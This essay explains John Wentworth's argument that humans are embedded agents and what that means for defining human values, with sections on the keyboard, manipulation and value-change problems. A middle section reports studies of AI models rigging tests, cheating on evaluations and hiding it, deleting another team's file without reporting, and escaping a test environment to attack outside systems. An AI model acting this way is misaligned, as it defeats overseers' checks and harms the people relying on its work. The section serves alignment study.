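# Wentworth's "Humans Are Embedded Agents Too" and the problem of defining human values

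## The model of agency the post rejects, and what it argues instead

*Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* is a short essay by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. He posted it on 23 December 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI, and on its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. The essay is about how to specify what human values are. Anyone who wants a machine to act on those values has to solve this problem before doing most of the engineering. Wentworth argues that many attempts run into trouble because they share an assumption from game theory and decision theory, that an agent stands outside its world, when people are part of theirs.

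### The agent outside the world

In the borrowed picture, an agent receives observations through fixed inputs and acts through fixed outputs. Inside, it has a world-model, which represents how the world is and how it works, usually with probabilities attached. It also has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent gives utility 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a dry walk with an umbrella and 0 to a soaking. If it puts the chance of rain at 30 percent, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, less than the 8 for taking it, so the agent takes the umbrella. At 10 percent, going without has an expected utility of 9, so the agent leaves the umbrella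 at home.

An agent of this kind is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, and the line between it and its environment is the Cartesian boundary. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, illustrates the idea with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he is never unsure what follows from what he already knows. He also doesn't need to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain.

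The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the ones with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all of these environments. But no computer program could run AIXI, so the agent has to be more powerful than any environment it can reason about.

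If people were like Alexei, there would be an obvious way to define their values. Watch what a person does, and look for the utility function that their behaviour maximises. Written out, a person's values are the function *u* for which each action *a\** that an observer sees the person take satisfies

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(\text{world})\mid a\,]$$

where "arg max" picks out the action with the highest value and the expectation uses the person's own world-model. The formula is a reconstruction. Wentworth does not write it out, but it is the simplest definition that all of his examples count against.

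Inferring values from behaviour is difficult even without embeddedness. A utility function *u* that gives every outcome the same number makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. And someone who leaves the umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or may just not expect rain; an observer can't separate the belief from the preference using the action alone. Both problems would also arise for an observer watching Alexei, who is not embedded in his environment. So when an attempt to infer a person's values from their behaviour fails, embeddedness is not necessarily the cause.

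### The agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with a second character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. They list four ways this complicates her life. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, let alone a complete collection of hypotheses to rule out one by one. She can reason about herself and change herself, for better or worse. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These complications are connected. For example, Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and an environment much larger than she is might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs are.

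An agent like Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant divide the open problems about such agents into four areas, while insisting that these are aspects of one problem:

- Decision theory concerns how an agent can pick the best action when its own choice is just another fact about the world, with no function from actions to outcomes for it to maximise.
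- Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent, from the inside, a world too big to fit in its head, and what it should do when it finds that its goal was stated in terms of the wrong picture of that world.
- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can hand its goals to a more intelligent successor, which may be its own later self, and be confident that the successor will respect them.
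- Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent made of parts can keep those parts from working against it or against each other.

The illustrated version of this material came out as a series of LessWrong posts in October and November 2018, and a lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019. The series' afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), explains why these abstract puzzles matter. In most cases it does not link a puzzle to a specific way an AI system could fail. The worry is that today's basic concepts of agency "don't transfer well to the more realistic embedded framework", and that developers may still be relying on them when they build much more capable systems.

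### Wentworth's thesis

Wentworth extends that worry to people. *Embedded Agency*, as he reads it, mostly covers the trouble embeddedness causes for designing reliable AI, and pays less attention to the same trouble in modelling humans. He argues that "many - arguably most" of the problems alignment researchers meet when they try to point an AI system at human values are the problems of embedded agents in general. He gives nine short examples and ties each to one or more of the problems in the earlier work. Six of the nine pose open questions, but he warns at the start that answering them is not the point. He regards each example as a symptom of humans being embedded agents. Fixing them one at a time would produce "a spaghetti tower", a heap of special rules with no common design, and he would rather address the problem closer to its source.

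The parallel with people was not entirely new. LessWrong's index page for embedded agency lists a shorter Wentworth post from June 2019, *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem*. One of the two people who wrote the original series also commented under the December essay that they had had the human case in view from the beginning. The commenter remembered first presenting the four-way division at a workshop run jointly by MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, so "parallels with humans was live in my thinking". The pair later showed the cartoon version at a 2018 summer programme, choosing the night before another such workshop so that participants could draw analogies in both directions. They had left explicit mention of AI out of most of the cartoon and used a picture of a robot to imply it. Wentworth added the application to values and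 the claim that the examples share a cause.

Wentworth hedges about how many alignment problems are embeddedness problems, but he says without qualification that all nine of his examples are symptoms of embeddedness. He supports this claim by describing each human difficulty and naming the class of embedded-agency problem it resembles. Resemblance is decent evidence for a common cause, but it leaves open whether a given difficulty would disappear if the person could somehow be a Cartesian agent.

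One way to test this is to ask what must be true for the formula to identify anyone's values. It rests on at least six assumptions, and each of Wentworth's examples breaks one. The sorting below is again a reconstruction, since Wentworth groups his examples by the problems of *Embedded Agency*, not by the terms of an equation.

| Assumption | Where it enters the formula | Wentworth's example |
|---|---|---|
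| The person acts through a known output channel | The observed action *a\** | "The Keyboard is Not The Human" |
| The person is separate from the world, and nothing in the world can alter them | The split between *a* and "world" | "Modified Humans" |
| There is a fact about what would follow from actions the person does not take | The expectation for every other *a* | "Off-Equilibrium" |
| The whole person has one *u*, which stays fixed | *u* | "Drinking", "Value Drift", "Akrasia", "Socially Strategic Self-Modification" |
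| *u* applies to real states of the world | *u*(world) | "Preferences Over Quantum Fields" |
| The person sees everything that follows from what they believe | The maximisation itself | "Unrealized Implications" |

The top two rows describe the Cartesian boundary from its two sides. An output channel is the part of the world that is supposed to carry an agent's choices and nothing else. If an AI system takes its instructions from a person's output channel, and that channel is an ordinary physical object, the system can gain control of it. This would be wireheading, which means obtaining the signal meant to measure success without succeeding. If the person is also an ordinary physical object, the system can alter the person too.

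The third row has a problem that is easy to miss. To say that *a\** was the best action, an observer has to assign a value to the actions the person didn't take. Demski and Garrabrant show how this goes wrong with an agent that cares only about money and has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the five. Then it gives taking the five a probability of zero, and the probability of any outcome given that it takes the five is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

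An agent that reasons by proof can choose a five-dollar bill over a ten. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each bill would bring, takes the five if it can prove that the five brings more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five. The first half would then be true because the agent gets five dollars, and the second half would be true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove "if this sentence is provable, it is true", it can prove the sentence. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds its proof and takes the five.

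People reliably take the ten, so they must handle their options in some other way, which can't be added to the formula until someone works out what it is. An observer who could predict a person with certainty would also get zero divided by zero for every action the person did not take. Of the six assumptions, this is probably the one that fails most clearly because of embeddedness, since Alexei never has this problem when his choices are not part of the world he is reasoning about.

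The case is weaker for the assumption of a single fixed *u*, which accounts for four of the nine examples. Demski and Garrabrant write only that Alexei's convenient properties are "partially made possible" by his separation from the game. A player who is separate from the game could still lose interest in it, or half want to stop playing. AIXI has neither problem because Hutter's equations give it one unchanging rule, which is a further assumption beyond its separation from the environment. Embeddedness explains how drugs, ageing and other people can change someone's values, but it less clearly explains why a person can want two incompatible things.

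Whether Wentworth's example in the last row belongs in the list depends on how "embedded" is defined. Demski and Garrabrant count being smaller than the environment as part of being embedded, and an agent with limited room to think will miss some consequences of its beliefs, so the example fits their definition. Someone who takes "embedded" to mean only "located in the world" would call it a problem of limited computing power.

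### What it would mean to define values

The essay ends without defining human values, but an exchange in the comments clarifies what kind of definition Wentworth was looking for. One commenter proposed that all nine examples were really problems about the boundaries of words. In this view, each example raises a question of the form "what is X?", and a good answer would mostly solve the example. For the keyboard, the question is what it means for a person to "say" something. For modified humans, it is what a "human" is and what counts as modifying one. Several of the others are about what a person's "values" are, with one emphasizing change over time and another emphasizing that a person has disparate parts.

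Wentworth's answer was "yes and no". He thought the commenter had found the right problems but given them a misleading label. Calling them problems of word boundaries suggests that the space of things is already laid out, and that we only need to draw a line around the ones that count as trees, or as values. He replied that nobody knows what the dimensions of that space should be for values, or whether such a space is the right framework at all. He saw the task as building a framework that translates intuitions about "values" and "people" into mathematics. Game theory did this for intuitions about strategic behaviour, information theory for intuitions about information and, more recently, work on causality for counterfactuals. Galileo and others had done it much earlier for physical intuition. It follows, as a reply in the thread noted, that the word "values" can feel fuzzy even if the thing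 people care about is not.

A definition, in this sense, puts an intuition about wanting into mathematical form, rather than giving a dictionary entry or listing the things people want. The naive formula does this, but its mathematics describes Alexei. Wentworth expects a better definition to exist because of a rule of thumb that if a kind of intuitive reasoning works well in practice, there is probably a framework that would express it mathematically. People reason about each other's wants fairly well, so the rule applies. However, the rule generalises from successes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of useful intuitions that have resisted formal treatment.

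Another commenter, Shminux, doubted that agency was the place to start. Because a world-model is part of the world it describes, Shminux thought the earlier questions were what it means for one part of the world to be a simplified representation of the rest, and what a world must be like for that to be possible. Wentworth strongly agreed and said such questions were the main objective of his research at the time.

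Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, faults traditional models for treating "agent" and "environment" as basic terms with a simple, stable relation between them, and for committing to a single way of dividing the world into variables. A Cartesian frame instead starts from the set of all possible worlds and adds an agent's choices and uncertainty, so one world can support many ways of drawing the boundary between agent and environment, though the frame has no term for what the agent wants.

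## Locating the human: output channels, manipulation and counterfactual choices

In the first example in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, an AI system communicates with its operator through a screen and keyboard. It tries to work out what the operator wants from the keyboard input it receives.

### The keyboard

Wentworth lists three ways this can go wrong. The system may seize control of the keyboard, on purpose or by accident, which would be wireheading. A cat may occasionally walk across the keys, and the system may mistake the result for a request. If programmers add a filter to remove the cat's typing, it may also discard input that looks confusing but that the operator intended.

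Any such filter needs a rule for telling the operator's keystrokes from all others. Writing that rule means deciding which events in the room count as the person expressing something, and the keyboard was meant to make that decision unnecessary. Wentworth grants that voice recognition would do somewhat better, but he expects similar trouble with it eventually. In his view, nothing in the world is "the entire output channel, and nothing but the output channel".

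An obvious response is to leave the system unsure which channel is the right one and let it learn. Wentworth rejects this in half a sentence, but the reason is easier to see written out. Let *c* be a candidate channel, *d* everything the system has observed and *u* a guess at what the person wants:

$$P(u\mid d)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid d)\,P(u\mid d,c)$$

Each term in the sum represents what the person wants, on the assumption that *c* carries all of the person's output and nothing else. The weights *P*(*c*|*d*) must add up to one across the listed candidates, even if that assumption is false for all of them. This kind of uncertainty therefore helps only if the assumption is true for one of the candidates. Otherwise, more data only moves the weight towards the least bad one, and the system could become 95 percent sure of the keyboard while still treating the cat's typing as its operator's.

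The system could instead treat each keystroke as an event with several possible causes, including the person and the cat. That is better, and it is roughly what people do, but someone then has to specify where the person appears in the system's world-model. Wentworth argued similarly in the comments that a system that learns no values and just asks a human to judge each outcome still needs to locate the human whose judgement counts.

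One commenter disputed the premise, arguing that engineers can always create a channel but can't make it safe from modification, so they can never assume that its output has a particular source. The argument drew on physical universality, roughly the property that the right arrangement of a region's surroundings can cause any change inside it. If the laws of physics have this property, no wall is perfect and no boundary around an agent is permanent. The commenter thought it "semi-plausible" that our universe has this property.

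On this view, the keyboard is a security problem with partial solutions, such as closing the door to keep the cat out and signing messages cryptographically. These measures guard fairly well against a takeover of the keyboard, but they do less to address the rest of Wentworth's complaint, because a signature shows only that someone used the signing key. The owner may not have meant the message, and may have expressed something more important by frowning at the screen.

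### Modified humans

If the designers define a human as whatever a neural network recognises as human in images, the system could drug or replace the operator. The network would still recognise a human as long as nothing visible had changed. Wentworth attributes this to the lack of a Cartesian boundary.

A blood test would catch some drugs, and a brain scan would catch more. But a test strict enough to catch every alteration to the operator's brain would also reject the operator after breakfast or a good argument, since both alter the brain. If the test allows for breakfast and arguments, it leaves the system some ways to manipulate the operator. The designers want to separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones, and no physical measurement can do that until someone has said which are which. Changes that people make to themselves on purpose complicate this distinction further.

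The drugs and the replacement depend on embeddedness, since a video game cannot drug or replace its player. Deception does not depend on it, because a game can mislead a player through the screen, the input that the Cartesian picture allows. An AI system could mislead its operator in the same way.

### Choices that never happen

People also base decisions on events that never happen. A nuclear power holds back from attacking because it thinks its enemy would retaliate, and while both sides hold back, neither expects a launch. An observer trying to learn a government's values from its behaviour would see the same decades without a launch whether the government's threat to retaliate was sincere or a bluff.

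In game theory, a strategy specifies a move for every position in the game, including those that play never reaches, so a threat is part of a strategy. This works because the rules list the moves open to each player. The physical world has no such list, so an observer has to explain in physical terms what it means to say that someone who did one thing could have done another. The difficulty of saying what the alternatives were is therefore a sign of embeddedness, but deterrence alone is not.

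Wentworth adds that values can depend on what didn't happen. He sometimes enjoys a meal less if he passed up something nearly as good, even when the meal was his first choice. People also often resent being made to do something they would have chosen anyway. A utility function that looks only at what a person ends up with can't represent this. The function would need the form *u*(*x*, *A*), where *x* is the thing obtained and *A* is the set of options the person had, because the same dish is worth more or less depending on the menu. An AI system that served a diner's known favourite without offering a choice would get *x* right but reduce *A* to one dish.

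A system that gives the diner a menu also has to determine what counts as an option. The menu might include a dish the kitchen has run out of, or one that the system can predict with near certainty the diner will never order. Wentworth asks what it means to "have a choice", in the sense that matters to people, and how to ground the concept physically. He offers no answer, but thinks a friendly AI would need one to allow people choices.

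### Whether common sense is enough

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He agreed that many problems in learning human values come from human embeddedness, and that a better understanding of embeddedness would help with a formal account of values, but he did not think a formal account was necessary.

Shah argued that an AI system needs common sense to be useful for most tasks of interest, so developers will build systems that have it. In his view, common sense already handles most of the embeddedness cases, and perhaps all of them. A human assistant, for example, wouldn't mistake a cat's typing for an order. Developers would still have to make sure that the system uses its common sense when it interprets instructions, which Shah expected them to manage, possibly just by giving the instructions in natural language. They would also have to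 make sure that it isn't trying to deceive them. He considered deception mostly separate from embeddedness, and thought that people could detect it in practice without being able to prove theorems about it.

Wentworth replied that being able to handle these cases doesn't mean people know how to automate the skill. He expected that pointing a system at common sense would take a theoretical breakthrough. Shah saw no reason why machine learning couldn't learn common sense, given that toddlers start out too literal and learn not to be. Common sense also helps with prediction, so almost any training objective should reward it. For example, someone who hears "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will better guess how many are in the bag by not taking the sentence literally.

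The disagreement then moved to what a system does with its common sense. Wentworth argued that if its objective is defined in terms of the keyboard, it may correctly infer that a cat typed the symbols and still have no reason to treat them differently. Shah accepted this for a system that maximises an explicit objective, but he had in mind one that people train to follow instructions by rewarding the actions they approve of. Wentworth answered that a system trained on such data learns to predict the data. The most accurate predictor would simulate a person at a keyboard in detail and output what that person would type, which may not be what the person wants. Predicting the typing also wouldn't solve any problem that a human typing at a keyboard can't solve.

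Shah agreed about the most accurate predictor but doubted that training would find it. Simulating the whole room is very complex, and predicting what the person wants is much easier, so he expected the learned policy to do the latter. He called this an empirical prediction, not a solution on paper. He said it would fail under unlimited scaling but might hold as developers trained more powerful systems. Wentworth agreed with all of that. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about what training would produce, which a better definition of values cannot settle.

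Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar challenge in a comment on Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which asks what in the world, or in an AI system's world-model, corresponds to the things people care about. Ngo argued that an advanced AI would understand English, so a person could pick out the right concept by describing it. Wentworth replied with an example. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he says he will press it if the AI designs him a fusion power generator. Even if the AI understands exactly what he means, it will still give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after he presses the button.

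Ngo thought this ran two problems together. He imagined a long conversation after which an alien shares the human concept of happiness but still doesn't care whether humans are happy. In his view, finding the concept is a separate task from getting a system to care about it, which he called the motivation problem. Wentworth considered part of the motivation problem to belong to the task of finding the concept. He held that whoever gives the commands or chooses the training examples has to make sure they pick out exactly what people want, even if something else makes the system willing to follow them.

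Ngo's division seems more useful for testing Shah's prediction, because a system can fail at either task separately. It may misread the wish, or read it correctly and do something else.

### What current systems do

Developers have since built systems much like the one Shah described. They train language models to follow instructions in ordinary language, partly by rewarding responses that people or automated checks approve, and these models easily understand a remark about a million packets of hot sauce. It is less clear whether they use this understanding when they carry out a task. Much of the evidence comes from tests for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's checks while violating the task's purpose.

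Some AI models break rules they have clearly been given. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute set models hacking exercises with limits on what they could attack or look up. Every model it tested for cheating broke the limits some of the time. In some runs, the model's written reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action. Four models behaved similarly in *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, an experiment that used a simple sorting task. When the task was impossible, the models often rigged the tests even though the prompt forbade it, and often acknowledged that this was dishonest. This is close to Wentworth's button example, because the models understand the rule but their behaviour is aimed at something else.

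Other cases look more like misreading. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, which AISI thought might reflect real misunderstanding. It is hard to be sure, because the models did not reliably admit what they had done and often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. This makes Shah's confidence about detecting deception look a little optimistic, although AISI can still often catch cheating by combining manual review with an automated monitor.

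Stating the wish explicitly helps separate the two explanations. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating. The drop could mean that many models didn't know what the tester wanted until they were told, or that they knew but gave it more weight once the prompt insisted, but the remaining 8.5 percent is hard to explain by an unstated wish.

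The widest recent comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

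The gap between 8.0 and 62.8 percent for two models from one company suggests that the details of training matter a great deal. AISI reached a similar view after finding no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. So having common sense does not seem to guarantee that a model will use it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that, of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, exploited shortcuts far more often. This fits Wentworth's worry about learning the signal. But OpenAI got to 0.8 percent without a formal definition of human values, since nobody has one. That is decent evidence for Shah's claim that ordinary engineering can achieve a lot.

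How far is uncertain, because a model's cheating rate isn't fixed. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Cheating also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A charitable reading is that they may have taken acceptance as a sign of what the people in charge wanted, but that doesn't explain why most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected.

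The rates also cover only the cheating that testers can recognise, while the fusion generator is dangerous because of what the person at the button misses. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when they are used. This gives a dependable count for the planted shortcuts, but it would still miss a side effect that nobody anticipated.

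Something like the seized keyboard has already happened. A configuration error had made one AISI exercise impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. Both episodes support the commenter who saw the keyboard as a security problem, because the scoring channels existed and the outcome depended on how well people had protected them.

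Cheating tests are less informative about systems that influence the person instead of the output channel. Gray Swan has separate benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative ways of steering a user). Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users, of which an AI classifier labelled 9.1 percent as sycophancy and 6.0 percent as reward hacking. Complaints are a poor measure of influence, though, because someone whom a model has flattered into approving of its work has little reason to complain.

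## Which of a person's wants count as their values

Even if an AI system has found the right person and can tell their typing from a cat's, that person may want different things when drunk and sober, or at twenty and at sixty. Five of the nine examples in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* concern such conflicts, and in each, a simple rule for identifying the person's real values fails.

### Simple rules that fail

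Society partly ignores the choices people make while drunk. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), an essay on what makes reasoning trustworthy, lists drunkenness with dreaming and exhaustion as states that compromise judgement, and notes that a contract someone signs while drunk may be unenforceable. But an AI system that ignored all drunk choices would sometimes override sober ones too, because people often drink to lower their inhibitions. Someone who has two glasses of wine in order to dance has decided, while sober, to let their drunk self choose about dancing. That decision presumably doesn't extend to remortgaging the house, so the AI system would also have to know what the sober decision covers.

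Using a person's present values fails when they have made a precommitment and their values have since changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. If the assistant goes by her present values, the commitment was pointless, since she made it for exactly this situation. If it goes by her original values, her earlier wishes override her later ones indefinitely. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction could do worse than either by soothing her worries about health until she is happy eating badly.

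Carroll and colleagues looked for a better rule. They modelled a person's preferences as a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first and loves once he believes them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's attitude at the time, it does better by converting him whenever there are more than two steps. If it scores every moment by his initial attitude, it won't convert him if he starts out sceptical, but it will keep him a believer if he starts out as one. The researchers compared eight notions of alignment, and all of them either allowed influence that seems objectionable or were so cautious that in many settings the AI could only do nothing. They also found that the same mathematics could describe a different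 story in which the influence seems desirable. So even a complete record of how someone's preferences change may not be enough to decide which ones to honour.

People's answers also vary from day to day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions spanning up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the case was difficult. Some seemed to settle on a simpler method of deciding, while others varied more randomly. A simpler method might come from reflection or from boredom, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

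Akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, makes it hard to infer people's values from either their actions or their words. Wentworth's example is people who play clicker games even though another part of them wishes they were more productive. An observer who goes by what they do will conclude that they want to spend their time this way. What they say is not clearly a better guide, because people also say what sounds good. Wentworth doubts that any single part of a person holds the "true" values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about preferences at different time horizons and levels of abstraction, where it is unclear which layer should have authority.

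Sincerity is also an unreliable guide to a person's values, because of social pressure. People are good at noticing the small signs of lying, so the easiest way to deceive others is often to deceive oneself first. As a result, people earnestly adopt the values of those around them. Wentworth connects this to the drinking example, in which someone gets drunk to have an acceptable excuse for doing what they already wanted to do, earnestly regrets it the next day, and does it again the following weekend. An AI system that counts only sincere statements would accept the regret at face value, but one that discards every value acquired from other people would probably be left with very little.

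The last rule is to accept people's current conclusions, but these can change quickly. Wentworth once completely changed a political position in about half an hour after hearing an argument he had not considered. A natural fix is to use what someone would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that this does not address the harder case, in which even a person's informed preferences change through drift, choice or a transforming experience.

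One commenter attributed such unrealized implications to finite computing power, not embeddedness, because an agent with infinite computing power could perhaps be embedded in its universe and still see everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent can also miss implications without being embedded. A chess player, for example, is outside the game but still misses most of what follows from its rules. The distinction makes little practical difference, because people have finite computing power. But if "embedded" means only being located in the world, the distinction is evidence against a single underlying cause for all nine examples.

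### Reward as evidence

In describing that example, Wentworth wrote of people revising "what-we-believe-to-be-our-values", which allows that the belief may be wrong. He and David Lorell built on this distinction between values and beliefs about them in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). People often say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they chased for years was really a social script. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and update those beliefs much as they update others.

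Facts about how the world is don't seem to establish how it should be, so it is puzzling where the evidence for these beliefs could come from. A second puzzle is what the brain's reward signals are for, since they affect what people value but clearly are not the values themselves. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats reward as evidence about what its owner values, which would resolve both puzzles. In this sense of "values", a person's stated preferences, their revealed preferences (the ones an observer would infer from their choices) and the pleasure they feel in the moment are only proxies for their values, useful but sometimes wrong.

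Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The diner likes the taste and so comes to value the dish. On learning that escamoles are ant larvae, the diner feels disgusted and values the dish less. The diner then hears that it is very healthy and values it more again, without any new reward signal, because the diner already values health. Finally, the diner reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That aversion would cause disgust whether or not the dish fits the diner's values, so the disgust is weaker evidence against the dish than it seemed, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

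Wentworth and Lorell give no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the diner starts out 70 percent confident that escamoles fit their values. If the dish doesn't fit, they will certainly feel disgust. If it does fit, they will feel disgust only when the insect reflex fires, which happens with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, after feeling disgust their confidence should be

$$P(\text{fits}\mid\text{disgust})=\frac{0.7\,q}{0.7\,q+0.3}$$

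A diner who thinks the reflex rarely fires, and puts *q* at 0.05, should lower their estimate from 0.7 to about 0.10. A diner who puts *q* at 0.9 should lower it only to about 0.68. Both feel the same disgust and started with the same opinion of the dish, but they have different beliefs about where disgust comes from.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed an idealised version of this model for AI agents. In their example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A reward-maximising agent, if it is intelligent enough, will wirehead by making its sensors always report 1. A value reinforcement learner instead tries to satisfy an unknown utility function, and uses the reward to work out what that function is.

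Everitt and Hutter showed that this change alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose the agent can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing has utility −1 and a one-third chance that it has utility 1, so losing has an expected utility of −1/3 and the agent should avoid it. But if it loses and also rigs its sensor to report 1, it will take the report as proof that losing was good. It can foresee this, so it expects a utility of 1. Everitt and Hutter therefore allowed only actions for which the agent's forecast of its reward matches what its beliefs about the utility function imply. This rule excludes rigging the sensor, which makes a reward of 1 certain when those beliefs imply only a one-third chance of it.

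Wentworth and Lorell credit Everitt and Hutter with the model and write that having beliefs about values allows people to avoid wireheading. The chess example suggests that people need more than such beliefs. Knowing about the insect reflex is what protects the diner. Everitt and Hutter thought that giving an agent a full account of how its reward might be corrupted would probably solve the problem, but they feared that designers would find the account too hard to specify. People seem to have such an account for familiar cases like insects and alcohol, but presumably lack one for methods of manipulation that nobody has tried on them yet.

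### Values as the best compression of reward

The chess agent has something definite to learn because its judge knows what counts as winning, but a person's reward signals don't come from such a judge. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell explain what beliefs about values could then be about. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, a "squirgle", that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that it compresses the video, meaning that describing the pictures as many views of one object takes less information than describing them separately.

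In the same way, they define a person's values as whatever consistent valuation best compresses the reward signals reaching that person's brain. A simple way to write this, which is a reconstruction, is

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\,[\,L(v)+L(\text{rewards}\mid v)\,]$$

where *L*(*v*) is the length of the shortest description of a valuation *v*, and the second term is the extra description needed to recover the rewards once *v* is known. Unlike the naive definition, this formula does not mention what the person does.

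Wentworth and Lorell say that the model may be false of humans. If no consistent valuation compresses a person's reward signals well, they write, someone who says that the person's beliefs about values describe nothing "would be entirely correct". In January 2025, Wentworth said that whether the model fits human cognition is an empirical question and should be testable. So far, their evidence has mainly been everyday examples, which show that people talk as if they have values to discover. Measurements of reward signals would be much better evidence.

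Wentworth and Lorell use the analogy to distinguish changes in values from changes in beliefs about values and from interference with the reward signal. If the screen consistently shows one squirgle earlier and a different one later, the squirgle has changed. Their examples of such a change in a person's values are ageing and pregnancy, in which the body changes what it rewards over a long period. If a viewer notices a feathery patch that earlier images also show, only the viewer's beliefs about the squirgle have changed. Likewise, someone may think they value power until they have a chance to gain it by stepping on others, when they feel squeamish and realise they always would have. If the left half of the screen turns solid blue, the viewer will suspect the television, because televisions often fail that way. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat a drug rush as a sign that something is interfering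 with the reward signal.

These tests work best on unrealized implications. If someone learns from a new argument that a policy harms people they have always cared about, they know more about what follows from their values, but the values are the same. The tests also help with Alice. She may have discovered that she never cared much about her health, in which case her commitment rested on a mistake. Or she may just be hungry, which is known to make food seem more attractive than usual. But if her values really have changed, the best description of her rewards contains an earlier valuation and a later one, and the model has no rule for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues tried eight rules for this problem, and none solved it.

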